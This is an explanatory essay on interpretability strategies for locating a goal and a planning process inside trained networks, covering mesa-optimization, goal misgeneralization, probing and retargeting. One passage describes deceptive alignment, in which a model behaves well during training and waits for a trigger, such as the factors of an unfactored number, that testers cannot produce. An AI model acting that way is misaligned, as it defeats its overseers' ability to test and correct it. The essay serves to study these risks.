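# Looking for a goal and a planner inside an AI model: interpretability strategies and what they assume

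## Background: networks, learned goals and the tools for looking inside

Interpretability is the study of what a neural network computes, using its weights and internal activity as well as its outputs. The field exists largely because engineers write the procedure that trains a network but not the rules that the trained network follows. Some proposals for making AI safe rely on interpretability to find both a representation, inside the model, of what it is trying to achieve and a process that searches for ways to achieve it. Researchers who found such a goal could read it to learn what the model would aim for in untested situations. They could also audit it before anyone relies on the model, by comparing it with what the developers intended. Or they could replace it with a different goal and leave the search process unchanged, which people in the field call retargeting.

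### Networks and training

A neural network processes an input, such as a screen of pixels or a passage of text, in a series of steps called layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds up the results and applies a simple nonlinear function, such as turning every negative number into zero. The resulting numbers, called activations, are the input to the next layer. The last layer produces the output, for example a move in a game or a set of probabilities for the next word. The weights, which number in the billions in a large language model, stay fixed once training ends, but the activations change with each input.

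Most current language models are transformers, in which every layer reads from and adds to a list of numbers called the residual stream. The activations at any layer therefore equal the encoded input plus everything the layers so far have added, as the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains. Some of these contributions come from attention heads, which mostly move information between positions in the text, and others come from multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs), which transform the information at a single position. Because the contributions add up, a researcher can remove or swap one of them and let the rest of the computation run.

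A network's weights start out random, and training adjusts them step by step. At each step, the model produces outputs, a training objective scores them, and an algorithm called gradient descent changes every weight slightly to improve the score. For a language model, the score is usually how well it predicts the next word. In reinforcement learning, the score is reward, a number the environment returns after the model acts, and the rule the model learns for choosing actions from observations is called its policy. Apart from crude pressures, such as a penalty on large weights, the score depends only on the outputs, not on how the network computes them.

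### Alike in training, different afterwards

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk et al., 2019) describes a cleaning robot whose policy aims at getting as much dust as possible into its vacuum cleaner. Another robot's policy might aim at clean floors instead. If the easiest dust to get in the training house is on the floor, both robots will vacuum the floor and earn the same reward, so gradient descent will leave both policies unchanged. In a home with a potted plant, the second robot will keep cleaning the floor but the first will vacuum up the soil, even though the designers made no mistake in the reward.

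More varied training would help if it included plants. But training may fail to separate two goals even when the data could in principle distinguish them. Hubinger and colleagues imagine a button that always turns on a lamp ten seconds later, and a model that is rewarded when the lamp lights. The delay reveals that the reward comes from the lamp, but training selects on what the model does, and a model that maximises button presses presses the button as often as one that maximises lamplight.

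Real agents show the same pattern. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on CoinRun, a platform video game with a reward of 10 for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the experimenters moved it to random places, the agents still dodged enemies and obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. Another agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze. When given a choice between a yellow gem and a red line, it went to the gem 89% of the time.

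Langosco and colleagues use the term goal misgeneralization for cases where an agent keeps its abilities in a new setting but pursues the wrong goal. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) extends the term beyond reinforcement learning to any trained model. It also requires that the model be able to achieve the intended goal in the new setting, so that plain incompetence doesn't count.

Such cases are weaker evidence of goals inside the network than the name suggests. Langosco and colleagues use a behavioural definition, which counts an agent as goal-directed if its path through the game is more probable coming from something optimising a reward than from an unoptimised device. Several goals can also fit the same path. The CoinRun agent might have been heading for the tall wall at the end rather than simply moving right, and it took further experiments to favour "move right". *A Review of the Evidence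 for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) concludes that nobody could yet demonstrate conclusively that examples of this kind involve a learned goal. An agent that presses "right" between jumps out of something like habit would produce much the same runs with no internal representation of a destination.

### Mesa-optimizers

Hubinger and colleagues made the worry about learned goals more precise. They call a system an optimizer if it searches internally through a space of options (outputs, plans, policies) for ones that score high on an objective explicitly represented within the system. Gradient descent is an optimizer by this definition because it searches through possible weights. A bottle cap reliably keeps water in, but it is not an optimizer, because its designer did the searching for its shape and the cap itself does none. A mesa-optimizer, from the Greek for "below", is a trained model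 that is itself an optimizer, and its mesa-objective is the objective its search uses. The term refers to the whole network running a certain kind of algorithm, not to a small agent inside it.

A little notation makes the gap plain. Write B for the training objective, M for the mesa-objective and θ for the weights, and assume for simplicity that the model finds the best policy for its objective. Then:

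- the model's policy, π(θ), is whichever policy maximises M, given the weights θ;
- training picks whichever θ maximises the expected value of B for the policy π(θ).

M affects the choice of weights only through the policy it produces. Training can therefore select any M that yields high-scoring behaviour on the training data, so it can select "dust in the vacuum cleaner" as easily as "clean floors".

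Why would training produce a searching model at all? Hubinger and colleagues offer a toy calculation. Measure optimization in bits, where one bit cuts the set of candidate policies in half. Suppose that training can apply P bits, that the environment contains N kinds of situation which each need a policy of their own, and that it costs f(x) bits to produce a model capable of x bits of search while it runs. Training has to spread whatever is left over across all N situations, whereas the model's own search goes entirely into the situation at hand. Each situation therefore receives

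(P − f(x)) / N + x

bits in total. As N grows the first term shrinks, and search by the model becomes the better investment. A few fixed rules solve tic-tac-toe, so nothing there favours search; chess and Go plausibly do favour it. Hubinger and colleagues admit that the assumptions are questionable, and they note a pressure the other way, since a penalty on computing time favours heuristics, that is, rules that give a good answer in familiar cases without working it out. They expected many models of the time to be networks of finely tuned heuristics and nothing more.

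People wanted to look inside models because, under this definition, whether a model is an optimizer depends on its internal structure, which can't be determined from inputs and outputs alone. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Evan Hubinger gave the example of OpenAI Five, a system that played the video game Dota 2 at a relatively professional level. It behaved as though it were trying to win, but he guessed that it contained many heuristics and no very coherent objective. A system that plays by heuristics and one that searches can behave the same way throughout training and still behave differently on new data.

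Another reason to look inside a model was that it might represent the fact that it is in training and behave well for now, so that training leaves its real objective unchanged. Hubinger and colleagues call this deceptive alignment. Testing such a model on increasingly unusual inputs may not expose it, because the model can wait for any one sign that training is over, so the testers would have to produce them all. Hubinger gives an example, which he credits to the researcher Paul Christiano, of a model that waits until it sees the factors of a very large number that nobody has managed to factor. The model could check the factors with one multiplication, but the testers would have no way to produce them.

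### The tools

In 2019, Hubinger and colleagues thought it would be hard to tell whether a given model was a mesa-optimizer, partly because researchers could see so little of what networks compute. Researchers can now see much more, but each of their tools can give misleading results in its own way.

A single neuron, meaning one position in the list of activations, often responds to several unrelated concepts, which complicates the use of nearly all these tools. Researchers therefore tend to look for directions, which are patterns spread over many neurons, and they measure how strongly a pattern is present by projecting the activations onto it. Barez and colleagues treat the idea that concepts correspond to directions as a useful approximation with known exceptions.

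A *probe* is a small classifier trained to predict some fact from a network's activations. A linear probe, the simplest kind, bases its prediction on a weighted sum of the activations. For example, a researcher might train one on the activations at some layer to predict whether the current word is a noun. Probes take little compute to train, but their results are easy to misread. The last part of this section discusses probes further.

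Most of the remaining tools involve intervention, which means deliberately changing activations or weights to see how behaviour changes. In *activation patching*, the researcher records activations on one input, copies some of them into a run on another input, and measures the change in output. For example, suppose a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" with "Paris". If copying in activations from a run on "The Colosseum is in the city of" changes the answer to "Rome", those activations carried information that the model uses. The result depends on which layer and position the researcher chose, and a component with a strong effect may still be a small part of the mechanism.

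*Ablation* removes a component's contribution, typically by setting it to zero or to its average value. Induction heads, for example, are attention heads that help a model continue a repeated sequence, so that after A B C A B it predicts C. Ablating them in small attention-only models impairs the models' ability to learn from examples in the prompt. An ablation that has no effect is harder to interpret, because networks often hold the same information in several places and another route may carry the behaviour when one is removed.

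A *steering vector* is a direction that researchers add to a model's activations while it runs. They usually compute it by subtracting the average activations on one set of prompts from the average on another. For example, they can subtract the average for requests a chat model answers from the average for requests it refuses. Adding the resulting vector pushes the model towards refusing, and subtracting it pushes the model away from refusing. Successful steering shows that the direction influences the behaviour, but not how the model normally produces it, because the added vector may disturb several features at once or work through a route the model seldom uses. Vectors found on one kind of text may also fail on another.

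Nobody has to choose a concept in advance to use a *sparse autoencoder*. This is a second, smaller network that learns to rebuild a model's activations h from a large dictionary of directions D, using only a few of them at a time. Its training minimises the rebuilding error plus a penalty on the coefficients z:

‖h − Dz‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The researcher then looks at which inputs activate each direction, and might find one that responds to words beginning with "s". That feature may not activate on "short", because a more specific feature for that word activates instead, so it is an unreliable detector. Barez and colleagues also report the more basic problem that two autoencoders trained on the same data from different random starting points often share fewer than half their features. A feature labelled "goal" in one might have no counterpart in the other.

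An *attribution graph* maps how such features influence one another on a single prompt. For "two plus three equals", a graph might link features for the two numbers to a feature for addition, and link that to a feature that raises the probability of "five". To build the graph, researchers train sparse features to imitate the model's MLP blocks, replace the blocks with them, hold the attention patterns fixed, and calculate how much each active feature contributed to each later one. In an 18-layer model, the imitation running on its own gave the same top prediction as the original on only about half of the test prompts. Researchers can make the match exact on a chosen prompt, but only by adding correction terms. Because the attention patterns are held fixed, the graph doesn't show how the model computed them.

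### Why a successful probe may prove little

High accuracy shows that a probe can extract a property from the activations, but later layers may not use that property. The information may be left over from earlier processing, or the probe may be detecting something that only correlates with the property, as word frequency does with part of speech. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020), probes recovered a property well above chance even when it was random noise irrelevant to the model's task. A powerful enough probe can even learn to compute the property itself, in which case its accuracy reflects the probe's abilities rather than the model's.

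A probe can be useful even if the model does not use the information the probe detects. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment on models with a deliberately planted trigger for bad behaviour, in which a linear probe separated triggered from normal inputs almost perfectly. That is enough if the probe only has to serve as an alarm. Someone who claims to have found the model's goal must also show that it plays a part in choosing the model's actions, since otherwise it is not a goal.

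Comparing a probe's accuracy with a baseline removes some of the doubt. Researchers can train the same probe on randomly assigned labels, which shows how much it can memorise, or on the activations of a network with random weights. For claims about goals or plans, the most important baseline is a probe trained on the raw input. The CoinRun screen shows where the coin is, so a classifier trained on the pixels could learn to locate it. If a probe on a middle layer also locates the coin, the network has kept that information, but this reveals almost nothing about the agent's goal. A probe could instead be trained to predict where the agent will be standing ten moves from now. If it does badly on the pixels and the same kind of probe does well on the activations, the network has done some processing that makes the future position easier to predict.

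Even if a probe does clearly better on a model's activations than on the raw input, the model may not use the information the probe decodes. Testing whether it does requires an intervention. Researchers can remove the probe's direction from the activations and check whether the model's behaviour changes, or patch in that direction's value from another run and check whether the behaviour shifts to match that run.

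*Probing Classifiers* (2021) stresses another limit, which is that the researcher has to decide beforehand what to probe for. A probe for the coin's position will never reveal that the network is tracking the right-hand wall. Even a correct label can mislead a researcher who doesn't know how the rest of the system uses what it describes. On AXRP, the interviewer, Daniel Filan, described a maze program with a variable called "my_utility", set to the length of the path, and a function called "my_maximizer", which minimises because of bad programming. Anyone who read only the names would conclude that the program looks for the longest path, when it actually finds the shortest.

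## What would count as an explicit goal or a search process

The maze program was short enough that someone could read it and correct its misleading variable names. A trained network has no variable names, so anyone who claims to have found a goal or a search process inside one has to say what would count as finding it. Researchers have proposed several definitions, and even quite simple programs can meet one but not another.

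### Listing options and scoring them

The definition of an optimizer from Hubinger and colleagues suggests a program that lists its options and scores each one. A simple chess program works this way. It generates its legal moves, the opponent's replies and so on to some depth, scores every resulting position, and picks the move that leads to the best position it can force. A researcher trying to find this kind of search in a network would look for representations of several candidate moves and something that works as a score for each.

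Many procedures that people call search don't list options and score each one. Gradient descent, which Hubinger and colleagues count as an optimizer, holds only one set of weights at a time. Binary search, which can find a name in a phone book by repeatedly opening the remaining pages in the middle, discards half of the remaining options at every step without examining each one. People don't usually list and score their options either. *Searching for Search* (2022), a post about how to look for search inside transformers, gives the example of planning a long trip. A traveller going from London to Tokyo notices early that any workable plan includes a flight, and plans around that.

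### A problem goes in and a plan comes out

In *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem* (2022), alignment researcher John Wentworth defines a search process as a part of a system that takes in a problem or goal, from a fairly broad range of possible ones, and returns a plan that solves the problem or scores well on the goal. The part may use "brute-force search", which means listing candidates and scoring them, or cleverer methods. The goal going in and the plan coming out must summarize the part's whole interaction with the rest of the system.

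Programmers have long written software with an explicit goal and a separate search process. In pseudocode from the slides for MIT's *6.034 Artificial Intelligence* (2004), an agent chooses a goal, builds a problem from the goal and the current state, and passes the problem to a function called Search. The agent then carries out the steps that Search returns, one at a time. A programmer could replace Search with a better function without changing any other line.

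A network has no function calls, so Wentworth states the boundary in statistical terms, as a *Markov blanket*. A set of variables B is a Markov blanket around a subsystem if, for someone who already knows B, information about the outside reveals nothing more about the inside, and the other way round. Writing I for the state of the inside and O for the state of the outside:

P(I, O | B) = P(I | B) × P(O | B)

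Once someone knows the destination entered into a car's navigation unit and the route it returned, finding out who typed the address or what was on the radio tells them nothing more about the planner's inner workings. The condition is about information, so it allows some physical interference. In Wentworth's example, a cosmic ray flips a bit in his brain's model of the world. The ray has an effect inside the boundary, but the effect is random noise, so it carries no information in from outside.

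A Markov blanket alone is easy to find. In a transformer, the residual stream at one layer, across all positions in the text, forms a blanket between the earlier and later layers, because the later layers receive nothing else. But it can contain millions of numbers and include everything the model has computed about the text. Wentworth's definition is harder to meet because it allows so little information to cross the boundary. A part with such a narrow interface to the rest of the model is *separable*, meaning that researchers could find it and change it on its own.

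A planner also needs information about the current state of the world and the effects of its possible actions. Wentworth puts this information in another separable part, the world model, which takes in observations and answers queries from the search process. The goal probably has to refer to things in the world model, since "reach the coin" is useless to a planner with no representation of coins. He calls the form of the queries a wide-open question, so researchers can't yet turn the whole definition into a procedure for inspecting a network.

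Some programs would fail such an inspection and still plan well. In a comment on the post, Alex Flint describes an agent that starts with any plan and repeatedly adjusts it. In each round, the agent samples several possible world models, checks how well each fits the evidence, and adjusts the plan slightly for each one, with larger adjustments for those that fit better. Flint argues that this agent should end up with the same plan as one that first works out what the world is like and then plans, though it will generally need more computation. Its memory never contains an overall picture of the world, and someone who had only the machine code might be unable to tell which part does the modelling and which the planning. Flint adds that it would be very interesting if someone showed that the most efficient version has to keep modelling and planning separate.

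### Narrowing down the possibilities

*Searching for Search* defines search more loosely, as narrowing a large space of candidates to one solution that meets some criterion. Narrowing 2^N candidates to one takes N bits of optimization, which can come from several sources. Many bits come from a good way of describing the problem. For example, chess masters remember positions from real games better than novices do because they store a familiar group of pawns as a single unit, an advantage that disappears when the pieces are placed randomly. These units leave out most of the arrangements that never matter, so a master has far fewer to consider. Other bits come from constraints. For instance, a player who sees a threat can ignore every plan that doesn't address it.

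If a network searches like this, a researcher who looks for a list of moves with scores may find nothing, because the network's candidates could be threats or groups of pieces instead. According to *Searching for Search*, nobody knew what form the goal would take in a learned search either. The goal is an evaluation function in Monte Carlo tree search, which game programs use to explore promising sequences of moves, and a coordinate in A*, a route-finding algorithm that uses it to estimate the remaining distance.

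On its own, "shrinking a space of candidates" is too broad a definition. An image classifier narrows the range of possible pictures down to one label, layer by layer, and few people would call that the sort of optimization to worry about. *Searching for Searching for Search* (2024) attempts a tighter definition. It breaks search into ten kinds of step, including generating options, eliminating them, comparing them and merging several into one. The options may be actions, outcomes or points in between, such as the chokepoints of a maze. The resulting definition covers any process that starts with some sets of options and keeps producing new sets until it settles on a single action. The author calls this definition "useless" as a guide to what to look for in a network, and suggests looking for individual steps instead, since "evaluating" is easier to define than "search".

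The same post raises the worry that many of the processes that would count as search have no single overarching goal. This matters more for anyone looking for goals, because a researcher could find a search process and still not know the model's goal. Hubinger and colleagues had assumed that a system that searches will have a coherent objective, but they said in a footnote that it was unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for one. Wentworth's definition avoids the problem by making the goal one of the things that cross the boundary, so it is the most useful of these definitions for someone who wants to read or replace a goal. But networks may search in other ways, so failing to find such a boundary does not show that a network doesn't search.

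### Working out the answer now, or having learned it earlier

Beren Millidge, in *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, draws a distinction that turns on when a system does the work. A *direct* optimizer works out its answer when the problem arrives. An *amortised* optimizer learns from many examples of problems and good solutions, and afterwards maps each new problem straight to an answer. The word comes from the idea of spreading a large initial cost over many later uses. In simplified notation, with x for the problem, y for an answer and R for the reward, the direct optimizer returns

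y*(x) = the y that maximises R(x, y)

and does this afresh for every x. The amortised optimizer returns f(x; φ*), where

φ* = the φ that minimises the average error of f(x; φ) over the training examples.

Millidge notes that a chess program searching a tree of moves needs only the rules and a lot of computing time, whereas an amortised player would have to see millions of games.

The two formulas differ in where the reward appears. A direct optimizer uses R every time it chooses. In the amortised case, the reward helped select good answers during training, but the finished function f may contain nothing that represents it. According to Millidge, an amortised agent repeats and generalises behaviour that earned reward in the past, rather than aiming at reward when it acts. Such an agent could be very good at its task without containing a goal for a researcher to find.

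Most capable planners combine learned responses with search. The Go program AlphaGo guided its tree search with trained networks that suggested moves and estimated how good positions were. Millidge thinks people similarly act on autopilot in familiar situations and plan deliberately when a problem is new and they have the energy.

In this vocabulary, a mesa-optimizer is a direct optimizer that training has produced inside an amortised one. Millidge expected this to be difficult within one forward pass (one run through a network's layers), because the number of layers is fixed and no layer can pass results back to itself. A commenter replied that nobody really knows what architecture direct optimization needs, and that the space of networks without loops is surprisingly rich. Language models can also get around the limit, because each pass produces text that later passes read. Millidge describes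 chain of thought, the reasoning text that a model writes before its answer, as a very basic form of direct optimization. A search spread over that text would not be visible in the activations of any single pass.

The line between search and heuristics may also be unclear in a trained network. *Searching for Searching for Search* points out that a network with a limited number of steps can only approximate a long search, and would have to do so by stacking heuristics. As these stacks improved, they would get closer to search, with no obvious point at which they became it.

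### Things that resemble a goal

An explicit objective is an internal representation of what the model aims at, which the model uses to rank options. Several other things are easy to mistake for one.

A *value estimate* is a prediction of how well things will go from a given position, such as a chess network's output of 0.7 for its chance of winning. If the rules changed so that the checkmated player wins, a program that searches for positions meeting a stated winning condition would need that condition changed. A network would have to relearn all its value estimates, because each one combines the winning condition with what the network knows about how games unfold. The distinction between a value estimate and an explicit goal isn't perfectly sharp, since a value estimate does rank options, and *Searching for Search* treats the evaluation function in a tree search as its target. But someone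 who decodes the 0.7 still doesn't know which outcome the network is predicting.

A *subgoal* is something the model aims at for the sake of something else. "Get to the airport" is part of almost any plan for a long trip, so a researcher who decoded it would learn little about the destination. One way to tell a subgoal from a final goal is to change the circumstances. If a traveller in London learns that a meeting has moved from Tokyo to Paris, she may take a train instead of going to the airport, but she still aims to get to the meeting.

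Some preferences exist only as a summary of behaviour. Hubinger and colleagues define a system's *behavioural objective* as the objective that perfect inverse reinforcement learning would recover. Inverse reinforcement learning is a set of methods for inferring, from what a system does, which reward it would be maximising. Even a brick has a behavioural objective, since it perfectly maximises a reward of 1 for doing whatever it does and 0 for anything else. The objective of a mesa-optimizer, by contrast, is one that its algorithm actively uses.

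### Five tests for a goal

Criteria from the literature on probing, editing and search can be grouped into five tests of a supposed goal, though this grouping is not standard.

- *Readable*: a researcher can decode the goal from the model's activations better than from its input alone.
- *Used*: changing the representation changes the behaviour to match. If someone changes "coin" to "wall", the agent should head for the wall. An agent that merely starts to blunder hasn't passed, since damage to almost any part of a network can cause blunders.
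- *Localised*: the goal occupies a few units or directions, so that a researcher can change it without changing most of the network.
- *Settable*: the model will pursue goals that it was never trained on when a researcher writes them into the representation.
- *Isolated*: the model is as competent at the new goal as it was at the old one, because the change left its other abilities intact.

A representation can pass some of these and fail others. Researchers found that probes could predict concepts such as "king safety" from the activations of AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program. But *Searching for Search* points out that king safety correlates strongly with the number of pieces on the board, so a probe could predict it even if AlphaZero doesn't use it. The same post doubts that isolation is easy, and asks whether anyone could make a network trained on addition treat 2 + 2 as 5 without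 destroying its ability to do arithmetic. Failures are also hard to interpret, because a goal that a linear probe can't find may still be represented in another format.

A goal that is readable and used may be enough for someone who only wants to know what a model is aiming at. Retargeting the model also requires the goal to be settable and isolated.

### Three systems, from the easiest to the hardest

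The tests give clear results for simple software but less clear results for a small transformer that learned to fit a rule to the examples in its prompt.

| | Route planner with a destination field | Table of next moves for one destination | Transformer that fits a regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readable | Yes | Only by following the moves | The examples are; the criterion shows only in the weights |
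| Used | Yes | Nothing to change | Yes |
| Localised | In one field | Spread over the whole table | In the one-layer case, but mixed with the fitting |
| Settable | To any place on the map | No | To new examples, but not to a new criterion |
| Isolated | Yes | No | No |

Suppose a car's route planner stores the destination in a field and runs A* on a map. The driver typed the address an hour ago, so the destination can be read from the field but not from the current inputs, which are the car's position and speed. (At the moment of typing, the field would only have repeated the input.) Overwriting the field changes the route to match. This works for any place on the map, including places no driver has ever asked for, and the new routes follow one-way rules as reliably as the old ones because the map and the algorithm are the same.

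Suppose someone runs this planner once from each of a town's 500 junctions, always with the railway station as the destination, and saves only the first turn of each route. A car that follows this table reaches the station from any junction, just as a car with the planner would. Under Wentworth's account, equivalent behaviour earns "no credit", and nothing in the table represents the station as a destination. An observer could follow the turns to see where they lead, but this amounts to watching the behaviour. To send cars to the hospital instead, someone would have to change entries throughout the table, and changing only a few could send cars round in circles. The planner did direct optimisation once for each junction, and the table is the amortised result.

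A larger table, with a column for each of 500 destinations, would have 250,000 entries and take the destination as an input. It would pass every test except that nobody could set it to a place outside those 500, yet a car using it would do no searching. (For richer tasks, such tables quickly become impossibly large.) The tests can therefore show that a system has a goal and how the goal connects to the rest of the system, but on their own they don't show that the system uses search to pursue it. Showing search takes further evidence, such as signs of intermediate candidates or plans that improve with more computing time.

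The transformer is a harder case because training produced it and nobody designed its algorithm. Von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, trained small transformers on linear regression. In most of the experiments a prompt contained ten pairs of numbers or vectors (xᵢ, yᵢ), all produced by the same rule y = Wx, and one further input, x_test, whose y the model had to predict. Every prompt used a new W, so the model could not memorise the rule and had to work it out from the examples. The ordinary way to do this is to look for the W with the smallest squared error:

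L(W) = (1/2N) Σ ‖Wxᵢ − yᵢ‖²

One step of gradient descent from W = 0, with step size η, gives W = (η/N) Σ yᵢxᵢᵀ. The prediction for the new input is then

(η/N) Σ yᵢ (xᵢ · x_test)

An attention head can compute exactly this. It compares a *query* from the current position with a *key* at each of the other positions, then adds up the *values* at those positions, weighted by how well each key matches the query. Without softmax, which normally turns the matches into weights that add up to one, the head's output is Σ vᵢ (kᵢ · q). The two formulas are the same if the query is x_test, the keys are the xᵢ, and the values are (η/N)yᵢ.

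This shows that a transformer could take a step of gradient descent, and von Oswald and colleagues then checked whether training leads to one that does. A trained one-layer model made almost the same predictions as a single gradient step. After a simple correction for scale, its weights matched the constructed ones, and a model using the average of the two sets did equally well. On inputs larger than any in training, the model and gradient descent got worse in the same way. The researchers also applied the trained layer repeatedly, although it had been applied only once in training. When they damped the step size for both the layer and gradient descent, the error fell in the same way for both. Models with several layers did better than plain gradient descent, and a variant of gradient descent that also transforms the inputs at each step described them well.

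Von Oswald and colleagues call these models mesa-optimizers, but what they found falls well short of a goal that anyone could read and replace. New pairs in the prompt change which W is best, but the criterion of least squared error can't be set freely. No activation encodes it, and the matrices that make squared error the quantity to reduce also carry out the reduction. The layer doesn't compute the error of any candidate W, and it updates the predictions directly without explicitly representing W. Reversing the sign of the values would make the layer increase the error, which is a crude change of goal. But the layer could not be made to minimise absolute error, because that gradient depends on the sign of each error, which a layer built only from additions and multiplications cannot compute.

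Whether this layer counts as search depends on the definition. It doesn't list and score options, but it does take in a problem and return a solution. However, the problems all belong to one family, and the model has only one layer, so there are no other parts to separate it from.

In a follow-up, *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023) trained models only to predict the next item in a sequence, as language models do. The first layer learned to join each item to the one before it, producing the pairs of inputs and targets that the later layers need. The network therefore assembles the problem and solves it in separate places, which is a little closer to Wentworth's picture. For deep models without softmax, 16 numbers per attention head in each layer could replace the original 3,200 with almost no loss. The researchers had difficulty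 connecting this compressed description to their theory, so they used linear probes, which decoded the next item more accurately from each successive layer. Gradual optimization would produce this pattern, but it is weaker evidence than the match between weights in the one-layer model. The trained models could also fit kinds of regression absent from their training data, though less well than they might have, because the first layer also joined each answer to the next, unrelated question. Von Oswald and colleagues call the result a toy model of mesa-optimization and say that it needs further study outside such controlled settings.

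Later work has narrowed the finding. *On Mesa-Optimization in Autoregressively Trained Transformers* (2024) proves that a one-layer model trained on sequences learns to perform one step of gradient descent if the data meet a certain condition, but that in general it does not perform plain gradient descent. *How Well Can Transformers Emulate In-context Newton's Method?* (2024) reports earlier research in which the layers of a trained 12-layer transformer resembled Newton's iteration, a faster method, more closely than gradient descent. All these models learned little besides regression. *From Words to Numbers* (2024) says that researchers were still debating whether language models trained on ordinary text do anything similar with the examples in their prompts.

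Linear regression also has an exact solution that requires no search. *In-context learning of closed form solution to simple linear regression task* (2026) constructs a transformer that outputs the least-squares answer to a simple regression problem directly. Such a model could make the same predictions as one that takes many small steps towards the answer, without optimizing. The paper describes as still unclear the experimental evidence that training produces transformers that perform gradient descent.

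## Retargeting the search: the proposal and the objections to it

People could give the small transformers that learned regression new examples, but not a new criterion. Wentworth's proposal for aligning AI systems depends on larger models having a goal that people can replace. In *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (2022), he argues that developers with good enough interpretability tools could change the target of a model's search process and then skip most of the more elaborate schemes for making AI safe.

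### The proposal

The developers first find the model's own concept of what they want it to aim at, such as human values, what the user intends, or corrigibility (roughly, a willingness to accept correction). They then find the search process inside the model and set its input, or rewire it, so that it looks for ways to achieve that concept.

Suppose that training rewarded an assistant model for good ratings from users, and that its search process now aims at good ratings. To predict the ratings, the model probably also had to learn what users want. The developers would look for the model's concept of what users want and make it the target of the search in place of "good ratings". The entry on *Natural abstractions* in a survey of AI safety research describes this as identifying the components that work like a utility function, which scores outcomes, and replacing every call to them with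 a call to "user values".

The proposal makes two assumptions. The first is that the model has a usable concept of the target. Wentworth bases this on the *natural abstraction hypothesis*, which says that many kinds of mind learning in the same environment end up with roughly the same concepts. The second is that training produces a general-purpose search process, which accepts a wide range of goals. He bases this on Hubinger and colleagues' argument that varied tasks favour models that search.

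If both assumptions hold, retargeting removes the *inner alignment* problem of getting a model to learn the goal its developers trained it for. Training may not distinguish a cleaning robot whose goal is dust in its vacuum cleaner from one whose goal is clean floors, but this would no longer matter, because an engineer could write in "clean floors" directly. The *outer alignment* problem of choosing a good target would remain. For example, a robot whose only goal was clean floors might throw away everything its owner had left on them.

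Wentworth thinks that the elaborate schemes tend to move the hard part of the problem from one black box to another, whereas retargeting would remove some of it. He admits that developers may find no ready-made concept of the target and would then have to build one from concepts the model does have. They would probably also need to retarget the search repeatedly during training, starting when it is only partly formed, so that the model doesn't become misaligned first. He would not want to try the method as it stands on a superintelligence, where a slightly wrong target could be fatal. He recommends it as a baseline, a simple proposal whose failures are easy to see.

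Researchers have since tried to retarget small game-playing networks, but the debate over the proposal is mainly about what more capable systems will be like inside.

### A search on a small grid

Much of the debate concerns heuristics, and even a very small search problem shows why they matter. Take an open grid of 5 by 5 cells, with (0,0) at the bottom left, and a program that can move one cell up, down, left or right. The program uses A*, which keeps a list of cells it could try next and always tries the one with the lowest score:

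f(x, y) = g(x, y) + h(x, y)

Here g is the number of steps from the start to the cell, and h is an estimate of the number of steps from the cell to the goal. A common estimate is the horizontal distance plus the vertical distance, ignoring walls.

At first the goal is at (4,4), the top right corner. Reaching a cell takes x + y steps and the estimate is (4 − x) + (4 − y), so every cell scores 8. The tie is harmless because every cell lies on some shortest route between the two corners.

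Now someone moves the goal to (4,0), the bottom right corner. If the program recomputes its estimate for the new goal, h becomes (4 − x) + y, and the score becomes

f(x, y) = (x + y) + (4 − x) + y = 4 + 2y

The five cells in the bottom row score 4, those in the row above score 6, and those in the top row score 12. The program goes straight along the bottom row and tries nothing else.

But if the designer stored the old estimate as 25 fixed numbers and nobody changes them, every cell still scores 8 and the estimate gives the program no guidance. The program will recognise (4,0) as the goal when it gets there, but in the worst case it tries all 24 other cells first. If it breaks ties by choosing cells with a small h, as many versions of A* do, it will tend to head for the old goal. The delay hardly matters on 25 cells, but on an open grid of 1,000 by 1,000, the program could go through a million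 cells with the old estimate instead of 1,000 with the recomputed one.

### What else would have to change

Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher at DeepMind, raised this difficulty in the comments under *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*. He doubted that the systems people should worry about would do retargetable search. He thought the idea that they would was a very specific claim about how intelligence works, and the arguments for it seemed weak to him. Search also takes a lot of computation compared with heuristics, and a model that can perform 10^15 operations can't consider 10^100 plans. It might well choose the best of ten plans, or a million, but then most of the work goes into coming up with those plans, and a new criterion for choosing among them may not achieve much. If a travel agent suggests only beach hotels, a client who decides that she prefers mountains still has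 nothing suitable to choose.

Wentworth suspected that Shah was thinking only of brute-force search. Shah answered that A* has the same problem, since someone would have to change the heuristic as well as the goal. He did not see how to do that, even knowing exactly what the new goal should be.

Wentworth replied that a system can have a general method for producing heuristics. The best understood such method is *relaxation*, in which you drop some of a problem's constraints, solve the easier problem, and use the solution as a guide to the original. For example, if you ignore the walls of a maze, the shortest route between any start and finish is a straight line, and its length is a usable estimate of the distance through the maze. The estimate on the grid also came from relaxation, and it was easy to recompute because its formula takes the goal as an input.

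Wentworth says people also plan like this. Someone who needs groceries may first look for a free hour, and only then think about how to keep the frozen food cold. The same first step would help her just as much in planning a meeting or a workout. Wentworth thinks most heuristics depend a lot on the environment and little on the goal, because the same few constraints, such as time and money, apply to most goals.

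The strength of this reply depends on how good the general heuristics are. The relaxed estimate ignores walls, so it is exactly right on the open grid. In a maze it favours dead ends near the goal, and a network trained on that maze could learn a better estimate. If the network learns where the dead ends are, that knowledge will still be useful after someone moves the goal, but if it learns each cell's distance from the old goal, it will need to learn new distances.

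Shah then asked what kind of system Wentworth had in mind. A system might be a search from end to end, which would turn its observations into a starting state, run something like A* towards a single built-in goal, and carry out the first step of the plan. Shah saw no reason why gradient descent would keep such a system's heuristics general, since heuristics made for its one goal would be faster. Alternatively, a system might contain a search as a subroutine. Another part of the system would generate useful subgoals, pass each one to the subroutine with a heuristic, and act on the plan it returned. The subroutine would accept many goals, but the difficulty would then be aligning the part that chooses them.

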